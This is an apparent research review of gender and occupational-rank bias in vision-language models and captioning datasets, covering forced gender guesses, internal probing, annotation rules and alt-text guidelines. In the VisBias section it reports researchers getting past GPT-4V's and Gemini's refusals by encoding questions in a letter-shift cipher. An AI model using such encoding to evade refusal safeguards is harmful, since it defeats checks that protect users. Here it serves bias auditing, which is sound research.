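Without examples, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision had an error rate 0.1 points lower for men than for women. The error rate for men was 1.9 points lower with eight examples of men and 2.1 points higher with eight examples of women. With four of each, it was 0.8 points lower, so balancing the examples did not completely remove the gap. Choosing the examples most similar to the new picture didn't help either, because COCO has more men, so the method selected mostly men.

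The effect was much larger on the VisoGender photographs, where the models had to choose between "his" and "her". After eight examples with men, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 86% of women, compared with 10% after eight examples with women. The model may have been copying the pronoun from the examples. This would also explain why the examples made almost no difference when Xiang and colleagues asked questions whose answers don't involve gender, such as whether a person is sitting or standing.

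Standard quality scores hardly reflected the change. Phi-3.5-vision's BLEU-4 score, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with human captions, was 35.8 with eight examples of men and 36.4 with eight of women. No model's average CLIPScore varied by more than 0.67 across settings, and the averages were between 25 and 35.

As a remedy, Xiang and colleagues kept the example captions but replaced the photographs with generated pictures of the same scenes. Most models then mentioned gender less often. This alone reduces errors, because neutral captions count as correct, so the researchers also compared only the captions that did mention gender. They report a smaller gap for three of four models. The gap shrank in 24 of their 32 comparisons, and the largest reduction was from 2.5 to 1.6 points. Most reductions were under 0.3 points, or about three pictures in a thousand.

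### People whose gender is not visible

Models make more errors, and more one-sided ones, when less of a person is visible. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) had CLIP classify photographs of people as male or female. Versions of CLIP were right for 92 to 96% of people when shown whole faces, but for only 65 to 76% when shown just the area around the eyes. For most prompt phrases, accuracy on the eye pictures was above 95% for men but often below 60% for women, so CLIP mostly answered "male" when it saw only the eye area.

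In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on images meant to contain no evidence of gender. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate over 800 images of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations, and a human annotator discarded any with visible gender markers.

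When asked to describe what "this person" was doing, the two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender. The word "person" in the request may have contributed to this. LLaVA, however, called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners male.

The researchers also asked the models, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and told them to answer in one word. The table shows how often each model answered "male" for some of the occupations, next to women's share of each occupation in the United States.

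| Occupation | Women in the occupation | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
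| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

Human annotators also seem to default to male, but the models answered "male" far more often than they would have by guessing in proportion to who does each job. All four models called hairdressers male in 88 to 97% of the pictures, and makeup artists were the only occupation that every model labeled mostly female. No model gave mostly female answers for an occupation in which most workers are men.

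The models can recognize the stereotypes. When asked to explain its reasoning about a florist, Qwen2-VL answered that people associate flower shops with women but that the job isn't specific to a gender, and guessed "male".

### What happens inside the models?

A model that answers "male" may still associate the picture with women internally. To look for such associations, Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS). A vision-language model divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. LALS compares these numbers with the model's representations of gendered words:

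1. Take two equally long lists of words, one female ("woman", "wife") and one male ("man", "husband"), and convert each word into the model's text embedding.
2. Take a patch's numbers at one layer and convert them into a form that can be compared with the words.
3. Find the 20 words closest to the patch, and calculate (female words − male words) / 20.
4. Average this over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

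If 14 of the 20 closest words are female and six are male, the patch scores (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.4. A negative score means the patch is closer to male words. The score was very close to zero for pictures without people, and it correctly located a man and a woman when both appeared in a kitchen.

On the ambiguous pictures, the researchers found three patterns:

- For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male from the start and usually became more so in later layers.
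- For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned increasingly female until about three quarters of the way through the model, then fell but stayed female.
- For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers and then dropped sharply, in some cases becoming male.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers filter out female associations but not male ones. A milder form of the pattern appeared in a version of Qwen2-VL that had not been trained to follow instructions, so that training doesn't seem to have created it.

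They also tested whether the middle-layer associations affect the model's answers. Removing a "gender direction" from the image patches at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL reduced the share of nurses the model called female from 65% to 30%. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the female share for three other occupations from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. The first test used only 20 pictures per occupation and the second used 30, but the effects are large.

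These experiments show that the associations matter, but not that their later decline causes the male answers. A model of this type produces its answer at the end of the text prompt, using information it gathered from the image patches in earlier layers. The model doesn't use the patches after the final layer, so a drop there can't change the answer. Adding the female direction in late layers also didn't change the answers, perhaps because the model had already gathered the information from the patches. The researchers caution that the added direction was also relatively weaker in those layers, and they leave open where the suppression happens.

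### Replacing a model's internal activity

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, looked for the layers that most affect a model's answers about gender. They asked eight open models two questions about a photograph, such as whether it showed a male nurse and whether it showed a female nurse. The first question named the person's labelled gender and the second named the opposite one. While a model processed the second question, they replaced its activity at one layer with a mixture of 40% from the first question and 60% from the second. They measured how much this changed the answer, as a share of the difference between the model's answers to the two questions.

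The language layers usually had the largest effect. In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the share rose from 33% at the first language layer to 65% at the last, while the vision layers stayed at about 35%. The figure for the vision layers suggests a problem with the measurement. In LLaVA, these layers process only the photograph, which was the same for both questions, so replacing their activity should have had no effect.

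Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the method can identify which layers developers should change. They weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5 one at a time and compared each layer's effect in the first experiment with the resulting change in a bias score. The correlation was 0.33, which with only six layers is indistinguishable from zero. Weakening the layer with the second-largest effect in the first experiment hardly changed the bias score. Weakening the vision layers changed it a lot, but the researchers acknowledge that this may simply have damaged the model's vision.

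They also stress that their method measures the effect of forcing a change on a model, not how the bias arises in normal use. Their estimates of the effect without a forced change were close to zero.

### Could the generated pictures contain cues?

A picture without a face can still suggest a gender through build, posture, hands or clothes. Experiments by Marin-Llobet and colleagues show that the models are sensitive to such details. Giving a construction worker a pink hat roughly halved the male score inside Qwen2-VL, and changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female score.

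The answers in the table also don't follow the stereotypes closely. The Qwen models labeled about 40% of the pilots female but only 12% of the hairdressers. Something in the pictures besides the occupation may have influenced the labels.

It is unclear which gender any hidden cues would suggest. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that Gemini's 2.5 Flash image generator overwhelmingly drew women when asked for "a person" or "someone". If its faceless hairdressers also contain cues that suggest women, the male answers are even more surprising. But naming an occupation can change which gender a generator draws. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), another generator, Midjourney, drew a man in 74% of 134 pictures for occupation prompts that didn't specify gender.

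Marin-Llobet and colleagues checked their results against real photographs and report that the answers and the layer-by-layer scores were similar. They used only ten images per condition, of construction workers and nurses, and some of the nurse images showed doctors. The match between the layer-by-layer scores was statistically significant for construction workers but not for nurses. They did not test photographs of hairdressers or florists, for whom the male answers are most surprising.

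The researchers suggest that models assume a figure is male more often than people do, but they didn't measure how people respond to these images. Asking people to guess the gender of the figures in the same pictures would help test this. If they also said "male" for 90% of the hairdressers, the models would be reproducing a human reaction.

### Does a forced guess matter?

A forced guess can exaggerate a weak preference, since a model that always picks the more likely word may answer "male" every time even if "male" is only slightly more likely. The 97% for LLaVA's hairdressers therefore doesn't mean the model gave its answers a probability of 97%. Publishing the probabilities of the two words would show how strong the preference was.

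A forced guess also doesn't predict which gender a model will mention when it isn't required to state one. LLaVA called 27% of the hairdressers female and 8% male when describing them, but called 97% male when forced to guess. Its descriptions alone would suggest that it associates hairdressing with women.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the forced question as a probe rather than a realistic use. They are more concerned about search and screening systems that use a model's internal representations directly. But in a preliminary test, 70 to 80% of the reference images closest to the images of florists and preschool teachers showed women, so such a system might have the opposite bias. This result is uncertain because the reference images showed women indoors and men outdoors, so the model may have been matching settings rather than gender.

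Forced guesses do occur in practice, however, because researchers now use vision-language models to label large image collections. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a Llama model with 11 billion parameters to classify 1.2 million faces from Google Images, and the model labeled 67.3% of them male. The study uses the share of male faces to measure how strongly a word is associated with men, so a model that labels every small or blurred face male would make those associations look stronger than they are. *Strike a POSE* (2026) similarly uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge perceived gender in an audit of image generators.

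A blind user might also ask whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman. When the picture is ambiguous, the best answer is that it's impossible to tell, but Marin-Llobet and colleagues' question doesn't allow that answer. A test that allowed it would show how often models guess when they don't have to.

### The newest commercial models

Most of the open models in these studies have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the commercial chatbots in the fashion study date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to newer or larger systems. Qwen3-VL, one of the newest open models, made few gender errors in its captions, and examples showing only one gender did not make it less accurate on the other.

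A search found no published test of how the newest commercial models assign gender to people in ambiguous pictures. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead covers whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images.

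## Do models credit men and women with different occupations and authority?

Vision-language models tend to name a male-dominated job for a man and a female-dominated job for a woman, even when the rest of the picture is almost the same. It is much less clear whether they also place men above women in rank. A test that compares doctors with nurses is about occupation, so it doesn't show whether models would label the man as the manager and the woman as the assistant in the same accounting firm. Many of the models' judgements about traits and skills favour women.

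### The same scene with a man or a woman

Photographs of male and female doctors usually differ in more than gender. To reduce these other differences, *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) introduces PAIRS, a set of 50 scenes made with the image generator Midjourney. Each scene has four versions, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Fraser and Kiritchenko checked by hand that the versions were otherwise very similar.

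In 20 of these scenes, the person could have either of two jobs, one with a higher share of women than the other. The table gives some examples, with women's share of US workers in each job.

| What the picture shows | Job with fewer women | Job with more women |
|---|---|---|
| A person in scrubs | Doctor (41%) | Nurse (89%) |
| A person in business clothes with a coffee | Chief executive (28%) | Secretary (93%) |
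| A person wearing a headset | Systems administrator (26%) | Receptionist (89%) |
| A person standing in a restaurant | Restaurant manager (47%) | Server (71%) |
| A person in an apron | Chef (22%) | Baker (60%) |

The researchers asked four models questions such as "Is this person a doctor or a nurse?" and told them to choose only one. An answer scored 1 if it named the job with fewer women, −1 if it named the job with more women, and 0 if the model refused or named something else. They asked each question three times, which gave 120 answers about men and 120 about women for each model, and averaged the scores for each gender. Choosing the job with fewer women 80 times and the other job 40 times would give (80 − 40) / 120, or about 0.33. An unbiased model could refuse to choose or use other clues, such as clothing, but its average score would be the same for men and women.

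All four models (LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, miniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP) scored significantly higher for men. They tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses, and the headset and restaurant scenes produced similar splits. These examples are less certain than the overall result because each model gave only six answers per gender for each scene. The models refused to choose in at most 14% of cases.

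A model could reach such answers from accurate employment figures. Suppose a hospital had equal numbers of doctors and nurses, and gender were the only clue. The probability that a woman in scrubs is a nurse would be 0.889 / (0.889 + 0.408), or about 69%, and the probability that a man is a doctor would be about 84%. A model that always picked the more likely job would call every woman a nurse, including the 31% who are doctors. Its answer would still be unwarranted, since scrubs don't show which job someone has.

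Several of the pairs also differ in rank, so the test can't separate associations between gender and occupation from associations between gender and rank. A model that calls a woman a secretary instead of a chief executive may associate women with secretarial work, with junior positions, or with both.

### Have newer models improved?

Fraser and Kiritchenko tested models from 2023. *GenderBias-VL* (2024) similarly shows models generated pictures that differ in the person's gender and asks them to choose between two stereotyped jobs. But generated pictures may contain the generator's own stereotypes, for example in how it dresses women.

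In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from 48 real photographs of chief executives, doctors, lawyers, teachers, nurses and cooks. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro image model to edit each face into ten versions, covering five racial groups and two genders, while keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. They then showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person earned more, which was more educated, or which the model would feel more comfortable approaching.

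The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally chose the man as the higher earner and the woman as the more comfortable person to approach. GPT-5 and Gemini also tended to choose the man as more educated, but the results for Qwen and Llama were weaker and mixed. Race also affected the income comparisons, in which the models often judged white men to be the higher earners and Black women the lower earners.

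Chen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the pictures in opposite orders, and kept an answer only if the model chose the same person both times. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. The remaining answers are good evidence that the face alone can affect a model's judgement. But the question forced a choice, so even a weak preference could determine the answer. The models may also have learned about real differences in pay, and a higher income doesn't necessarily mean authority over someone else.

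*Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of four models on healthcare jobs, also found that gender bias followed stereotypes and varied by profession. Age bias was stronger than gender bias in all four models.

### Can models tell which person is the doctor?

To describe a man and a woman at work, a model has to identify who has which role. The pronoun test in *VisoGender* measures this with 690 photographs covering 23 occupations. In "the doctor and his/her patient", the pronoun should match the doctor's gender. The table shows how often four of the eight models chose the correct pronoun.

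| Model | One person | Two people of the same gender | A man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% | 79% | 36% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on two billion pairs | 96% | 77% | 44% |
| BLIP-2 | 92% | 93% | 60% |
| GIT | 96% | 97% | 48% |

Across eight models, accuracy on photographs of a man and a woman ranged from 29% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers describe these results as close to random, but CLIP's 36% on 230 photographs is too low to be chance. CLIP chose the pronoun that fitted the patient more often than the one that fitted the doctor. The researchers suggest that CLIP loses the distinction between the two people because it reduces a phrase to a single numerical summary.

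Whether results favoured men or women depended on the model and the task. On the mixed pairs, CLIP was 35 percentage points more accurate for women in the named occupation than for men, while BLIP-2 was 9 points more accurate for men. BLIP-2's errors also tended to follow employment patterns, with better results for men in jobs that employ few women. When the researchers used CLIP to search for images with gender-neutral phrases such as "the doctor and their patient", it ranked pictures of male professionals higher, although it had been more accurate with "her" in the pronoun test.

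Newer open models still have this problem, as Xiang and colleagues' tests on the two-person photographs showed.

### Does asking for reasons help?

A face is poor evidence of someone's job, and a model might take this into account if it has to justify its answer. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) tested this with five open models and 420 cropped photographs of faces. The models chose from 32 occupations, first without explaining their choice and then with an explanation. In another version, they named their top three choices and explained them.

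The models chose "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for women, and "business owner" and "criminal" more often for men. Asking the models for reasons did not remove these patterns. It made "homemaker", "criminal" and "business owner" less concentrated in particular groups, but made "social worker" more concentrated. The total for "criminal" fell from 8 to 5 across the five models, which is too small a change to mean much. The models also chose "business owner" for fewer women when they gave reasons, so not every change reduced the stereotype.

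The models' explanations were often unconvincing. One Qwen model cited a smile as a reason for calling a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker. Desai and colleagues suspect that the models were justifying choices they had made on other grounds.

The prompts support that suspicion. They required the model to write the occupation before the reasoning, and models of this kind write from left to right, so the reasoning could not influence the occupation already written. The experiment tested whether asking for a justification changes the answer, but did not test whether reasoning beforehand would help. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, so it also doesn't show how current reasoning models behave.

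### Direct questions and everyday tasks

Models may avoid stereotypes when a question is obviously about bias but use them in ordinary tasks. Huang and colleagues tested for this in VisBias, using their photographs of people at work. They asked models directly about each person's income, education, politics and religion, and separately asked them to describe the photographs.

GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the multiple-choice questions. The researchers then wrote the questions in a code that moves each letter three places along the alphabet, so "boss" becomes "ervv". GPT-4V and Gemini answered the coded questions, but GPT-4o still refused. Gemini and LLaVA estimated higher incomes for men, and Gemini and GPT-4V more often assigned men higher levels of education.

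The models also wrote 16 descriptions of each photograph. Gemini used "doctor" disproportionately for men, and LLaVA used "nurses" disproportionately for women. The photographs of each occupation were balanced by gender, so the choice of pictures doesn't explain the difference. This is useful evidence because nobody asked the models to name a job. But the published word lists don't show whether the models called the female doctors "nurses", "physicians" or simply "women".

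For another everyday task, the researchers gave models a picture of a personal information form with five of its 20 fields filled in and asked them to guess the rest. They looked for answers that strongly affected other answers, such as an occupation that changed the guesses about religion. Some of these links are reasonable, such as the one between being under 18 and being a student, so people then rated 370 of the links for bias.

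Huang and colleagues conclude that bias was stronger in the form-filling task than in the direct questions. But the comparison is hard to interpret because they measured bias differently in the two tasks and counted refusals as unbiased. The form also contained no photograph of a person. Their main examples concern religion, ethnicity, hobbies and personality, so the form-filling task adds little to the evidence on gender and authority.

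### Traits and skills

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* asked 22 open models about 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations. It used 5,000 photographs and measured bias with YGap, the difference between the models' "Yes" answers for men and for women.

| Questions about | More "Yes" for men | More "Yes" for women |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Lead, work under pressure | Communicate effectively, maintain consistency, multitask, effectively plan, follow protocols |
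| Occupations | Construction worker, labourer, carpenter, mechanic, chief | Hairdresser, nurse, designer, secretary, receptionist |

The models therefore associated more skills with women than with men, but did not associate leadership with women. Psychologists often find that people associate men with agency, such as taking charge and working independently, and women with concern for others. The models only partly followed this pattern, since they associated planning and multitasking with women and did not particularly associate independent work with men.

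The personality results also did not show a simple preference for men. The models more often called men moody, arrogant, stubborn and irritable. They associated most positive traits more with women, although they associated "humble" more with men.

Three of the newer and more capable models, all from the InternVL2 family, gave significantly different answers for men and women on more than 80% of the occupations. The figure was below 40% for most of the older LLaVA-1.5 models. These percentages don't reflect the size of the differences, so a model with many small differences could look more biased than one with a few large ones.

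Open-ended text gives mixed results too. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* counted words related to competence in InstructBLIP's descriptions of people in matched images. For computer programmers, the average count was 30 for young women and 13 for young men, but 14 for thin women and 23 for thin men. A higher count for women could still reflect a stereotype, since people also remark on competence when they didn't expect it.

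### Who is in charge?

Fraser and Kiritchenko asked models five questions about social status for 20 everyday scenes, including "Is this person the boss or the employee?" They compared only Black people with white people and did not report results by gender, although the pictures would allow that comparison. Three of the four models gave white people higher status overall, and the difference was significant in two. On the question about the boss, the differences were small and mixed.

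Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias*, tested three multilingual versions of CLIP, a contrastive model, in ten languages. They compared portraits with phrases such as "a photo of a powerful person", using six words for high agency (powerful, high-status, dominating, wealthy, confident and competitive) and six for low agency (powerless, low-status, dominated, poor, meek and passive).

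For two groups with average scores p_A and p_B, their measure is

skew = max(|p_A − p_B| / p_B, |p_B − p_A| / p_A)

Scores of 0.30 and 0.20 give a skew of 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 whichever group has the higher score, so the measure can't show whether the models associated power with men or with women. The published figures also conflict. For the model NLLB-CLIP in English, the gender skew for agency is 0.16 in the paper's text, 2.58 in one of its tables and 0.07 in another. The study therefore can't support a conclusion about gender and authority.

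Image generators provide clearer evidence. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 with prompts for two people in the same field, one senior (manager, supervisor, leader or CEO) and one junior (assistant, employee, worker or intern). Combining these roles with 36 occupations and putting the senior person on either the left or the right gave 1,152 prompts, but the researchers generated only 216 pictures because of the cost.

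They also asked for pictures of two people, one in a stereotypically male job and one in a stereotypically female job, and for pictures of a single person. Crowdworkers judged the gender of each figure. The researchers gave each figure a score of 1 if it matched the stereotype and −1 if it did not, then averaged the scores. The table converts their averages into percentages.

| What DALL-E 3 drew | One person per picture | Two people per picture |
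|---|---|---|
| Male-stereotyped jobs as men | 35% | 75% |
| Female-stereotyped jobs as women | 75% | 73% |
| Senior roles as men | 36% | 60% |
| Junior roles as women | 69% | 59% |

When DALL-E 3 drew one person, it produced mostly women for both senior and junior roles. When it drew the two roles together, men made up 60% of the senior figures and 41% of the junior ones. This 19-percentage-point gap is evidence of a link between gender and rank, but the corresponding gap for stereotyped jobs was larger, at 47 points.

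Rank alone may not explain even the smaller gap, because the researchers' list of male-stereotyped jobs includes "manager", "supervisor" and "CEO", and their female-stereotyped list includes "assistant". The results also come from a single generator, DALL-E 3, because the version of Stable Diffusion they tried usually failed to draw two people. The prompts specified the ranks and left the genders to DALL-E 3, whereas a caption writer sees two people and decides whether one is the boss.

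The stories in Xu and Wang's study come closer to that decision. Each prompt combined a picture of two people with a relationship, such as an attending physician and a general physician, and asked for a story about a man and a woman, leaving the model to choose who had which role. Two people checked that each picture gave both figures similar prominence and did not reveal the relationship.

The results here were mostly in the opposite direction. According to one judge model's ratings, all six story-writing models gave women higher status than men in 52% to 63% of the stories where it detected a status difference. Women were also more often the main character, which may have influenced the status ratings. These percentages combine workplace hierarchies with relationships between couples, teammates and clients, so they don't directly measure who becomes the boss.

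A search found no study that had models freely caption pictures of a man and a woman at work and counted whom the captions put in charge. The pattern in the Flickr30K captions, where annotators made the man the woman's boss, has therefore not been shown in model captions. The closest support comes from DALL-E 3's pictures of senior and junior colleagues and from models' greater tendency to describe a man as able to lead, but the generated stories suggest the opposite.

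## What should annotators be told about gender and role?

The Flickr30K annotators who wrote "her boss" were working under a rule against unfounded assumptions, and the examples that came with the rule may help explain why they broke it. *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier, 2013) reproduces the test and guidelines for Flickr8K, the smaller collection whose procedure Flickr30K reused. The two sentences labeled as speculation are both about a dog's feelings. One says the dog is angry because it is hungry, and the other says it is angry because it is wearing a hat. No example warns against guessing a person's gender, job or rank.

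The researchers also told judges how to score finished captions. For a picture of a man and a woman walking a dog, their list of good descriptions includes "couple", although the two could be siblings or neighbours.

COCO's rules have a similar gap. Chen and colleagues told writers to describe the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, use at least eight words and not begin with "There is". Writers also could not use proper names, describe what might have happened in the past or future, or describe what someone might say. None of the seven rules mentions gender, jobs or rank. They forbid predicting that a woman will lose her job, but they allow calling the man beside her "her boss". The minimum length also excludes some captions that assume neither gender nor role, such as "Two people are standing in a room", which is one word too short.

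Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) adapted this design in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* for VizWiz-Captions, a set of 39,181 pictures that blind people took with their phones. They asked workers to describe everything that "may be important to a person who is blind", but the instructions they quote don't explain what that includes. A worker could take the phrase as a reason to say which person is the boss, or as a reason to be cautious about saying so, because a blind reader can't check the caption against the picture. The captions are unlikely to show which reading workers chose, because the dataset's creators removed pictures of faces for privacy, according to *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment* (2023).

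Instead of guessing at a blurred or dark picture, workers could press a button that filled in a ready-made sentence saying the quality was too poor. At least one of the five workers pressed it for 31.5% of the pictures. They had no similar button for when they couldn't tell a person's gender or job.

Google's Conceptual Captions had no annotators to instruct, but its software replaces names with types such as "actor", so the person's job appears in the caption.

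### Labels that allow "unknown"

A useful instruction about gender has to cover pictures that don't show it clearly. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) wrote one for Google's Open Images in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*. Their annotators labelled people instead of writing captions, but a captioning project could adapt the wording.

The original Open Images procedure missed many people. Software proposed labels for each picture, annotators confirmed or rejected them, and other annotators then drew boxes around whatever matched the most specific confirmed labels. If the confirmed labels were "person" and "woman", they boxed the women and skipped the men. In one wedding picture, the bride has a box but the groom doesn't, and in a military picture, a woman in uniform has no box.

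For the new labels, called MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People), annotators drew boxes around everyone in 100,000 images and labeled each person's gender presentation as "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown". Under the guidelines, no single feature determines the label, and someone may present as masculine while wearing jewelry. The example pictures include women with short hair. Schumann and colleagues left out "non-binary" because a picture can't show how a person identifies.

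The table compares the two sets of labels for the same images. For the original set, the researchers counted "woman" and "girl" as feminine, "man" and "boy" as masculine, and plain "person" as unknown.

| Boxes | Original labels | MIAP | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 76,283 | 100,672 | 32% |
| Masculine | 143,320 | 174,047 | 21% |
| Unknown | 138,267 | 179,612 | 30% |
| All | 357,870 | 454,331 | 27% |

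The relabelling added boxes to about 30% of the images. It raised the feminine share of people with an assigned gender only slightly, from 35% to 37%. Annotators chose "unknown" for 40% of people, so they do use the option. But this doesn't prove that the new guidelines made them more cautious, because plain "person" boxes already made up 39% of the original set.

To see whose boxes had been missing, the researchers used normalized pointwise mutual information,

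nPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

which is zero when x and y occur together as often as chance predicts, and one when they always do. For each label, they subtracted its score with complete images from its score with images that had missing boxes. The difference was 0.365 for feminine and 0.251 for masculine, so the gaps were more closely associated with women. They suspect that the word "girl" is partly responsible. Some annotators use it for adults and others only for children, so one might confirm "girl" for a picture of several women and another might box only the youngest. Caption writers could have the same disagreement unless their instructions say at what age to stop using "girl".

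Schumann and colleagues oppose using the labels to build gender classifiers. As a precaution, the released data lists the gender of everyone labelled young as "unknown". A study of how often annotators can't tell a person's gender therefore needs to exclude everyone labelled young.

### Should a caption name gender?

Guidelines differ on how to describe people whose gender presentation is clear. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compares Facebook's automatic alt-text with the guidelines of two museums. *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 25 screen reader users, all of whom were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Bennett recruited them largely through activist groups, so their views may not be typical of blind people. But they rely on descriptions and know what it is like to be described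 wrongly.

Annotators could write "person" unless gender matters to the picture. The Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago does this, and names gender only where it is "clearly evident and verifiable". "Person" is never wrong, whereas a wrong gender word can hurt the person pictured and mislead a reader who can't check it. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender people whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed said misrepresentation had affected them particularly badly. Some participants also feared mentioning appearance in every caption would draw more attention to it than sighted viewers normally give it.

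Facebook went further when it introduced automatic alt-text in 2016. It started with the 200 concepts that annotators most often considered prominent in a sample of photographs and removed 103, including "man" and "woman". By 2021 it had expanded the list to 1,200 concepts but had not said whether its gender policy had changed.

The difficulty with this approach is deciding when gender matters. It matters in a photograph that illustrates an article about women in management, but a crowdworker who sees only the photograph can't know about the article.

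Annotators can also describe what is visible, such as hair and clothes, and let readers draw their own conclusions. In Bennett and colleagues' study, 24 of the 25 participants preferred this to identity labels when the writer can't ask the person how they identify. The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York recommends it for people whose gender is unknown. Its example describes one person in a halter top and another pushing back long hair, and refers to each as "they". Hanley and colleagues see its appeal because the people pictured can still define their own gender, and blind readers can make inferences privately, as sighted people do.

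However, the writer still chooses the clues. Hanley and colleagues point out that if a description contains only "person" and "red nail polish", readers may give the nail polish too much weight. Wan and colleagues found that many physical descriptions suggest a gender without naming one. Readers also need some visual knowledge to interpret the clues. Eight of Bennett and colleagues' participants had no visual memories of people's features, and one who had never been able to see said there was a lot about gendered fashion they didn't know. For such readers, "a halter top" may be less informative than "a woman".

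Bennett and colleagues' participants always wanted others to describe them in the words they use for themselves. A friend can ask, and a museum can often look up what someone has said publicly. This avoids guessing, but it needs the person's consent, because some people are open about their gender only with certain audiences. A crowdworker describing a stranger from Flickr can't ask, but a web page's author sometimes can. Developers may lose that advantage when they replace the author's alt-text with a model's caption.

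The argument for naming gender is equal access. Cooper Hewitt's general rule is that "if you are able to see something it should be shared" with people who can't. One of Bennett and colleagues' participants, a deafblind man, argued online with an activist, who told him he was communicating like a typical man talking to a woman. He hadn't known she was a woman, though a sighted person would probably have known from her profile picture. Some non-binary and transgender participants wanted captions to state their gender correctly, as a form of recognition. Two participants thought that sighted writers who assume someone's gender should state that assumption, because leaving it out hides from blind readers what others have concluded.

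Writers could mark a conclusion about a person's gender as an impression, as in "someone who appears to be a woman". Facebook tried showing its software's confidence level for each label, but users found this "cumbersome and hard to interpret", so it began every description with "Image may contain" instead.

These positions conflict over people whose presentation is clear. None of them supports calling a distant surfer in a wetsuit "a man", because the surfer's gender is neither visible nor known. Even Cooper Hewitt, which favours full description, tells writers not to assume gender. An instruction to write "person" when the picture doesn't show gender should therefore be fairly uncontroversial, yet neither COCO's rules nor Flickr8K's include it.

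### Rewriting the whiteboard caption

As an example of these rules, suppose that in the invented whiteboard photograph, the person pointing at the chart has short hair and a dark suit, and the person with the notebook has long hair and a green dress.

| Rule | Caption |
|---|---|
| No rule | A manager shows a chart to his assistant. |
| Leave gender out | One person points to a chart on a whiteboard while another holds a notebook. |
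| Describe visible presentation | A person with short hair and a dark suit points to a chart on a whiteboard. A person with long hair and a green dress holds a notebook. |

The gender-free caption is true, and its text doesn't link either gender to a role. But it won't help someone who searches captions for "woman with a notebook", and readers may still imagine a man explaining something to a woman.

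The caption that describes hair and clothes gives blind readers more of the cues sighted viewers use, but it is twice as long. Most readers will probably conclude from it that a man is pointing and a woman is taking notes. A model can also learn to connect suits with presenting and dresses with note-taking, so it may learn the stereotype even without any gender words.

Both rewritten captions also leave out "manager" and "assistant", which a gender rule doesn't require. "A manager shows a chart to their assistant" contains no gender words but still includes a difference in rank that the picture doesn't show. Annotators therefore need a separate rule that they should name a job or rank only if something in the picture shows it, such as a badge with a job title, and otherwise describe what the person is doing. They would write "a person in scrubs" unless the picture showed whether the person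 was a doctor or a nurse.

The museums already treat ethnicity this way. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both, explains that their descriptions include skin colour but not ethnicity because "one can be seen, and the other one is inferred". The same distinction applies to role, since an annotator can see that a person is pointing at a chart but usually has to infer that the person is someone's manager.

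A strict role rule will sometimes remove a correct guess, and it can make a description less useful when the writer knows the person's role. Cooper Hewitt allows background knowledge when it helps people understand an image, so a curator who knows that a portrait shows a company's founder can say so. A crowdworker looking at a picture of an unfamiliar office has no such knowledge.

### What companies do

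Google's Cloud Vision service stopped returning labels such as "man" and "woman" on 19 February 2020 and now returns labels such as "person". Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* justify the change on the grounds that gender "cannot be inferred by appearance". As of August 2026, they listed no reversal.

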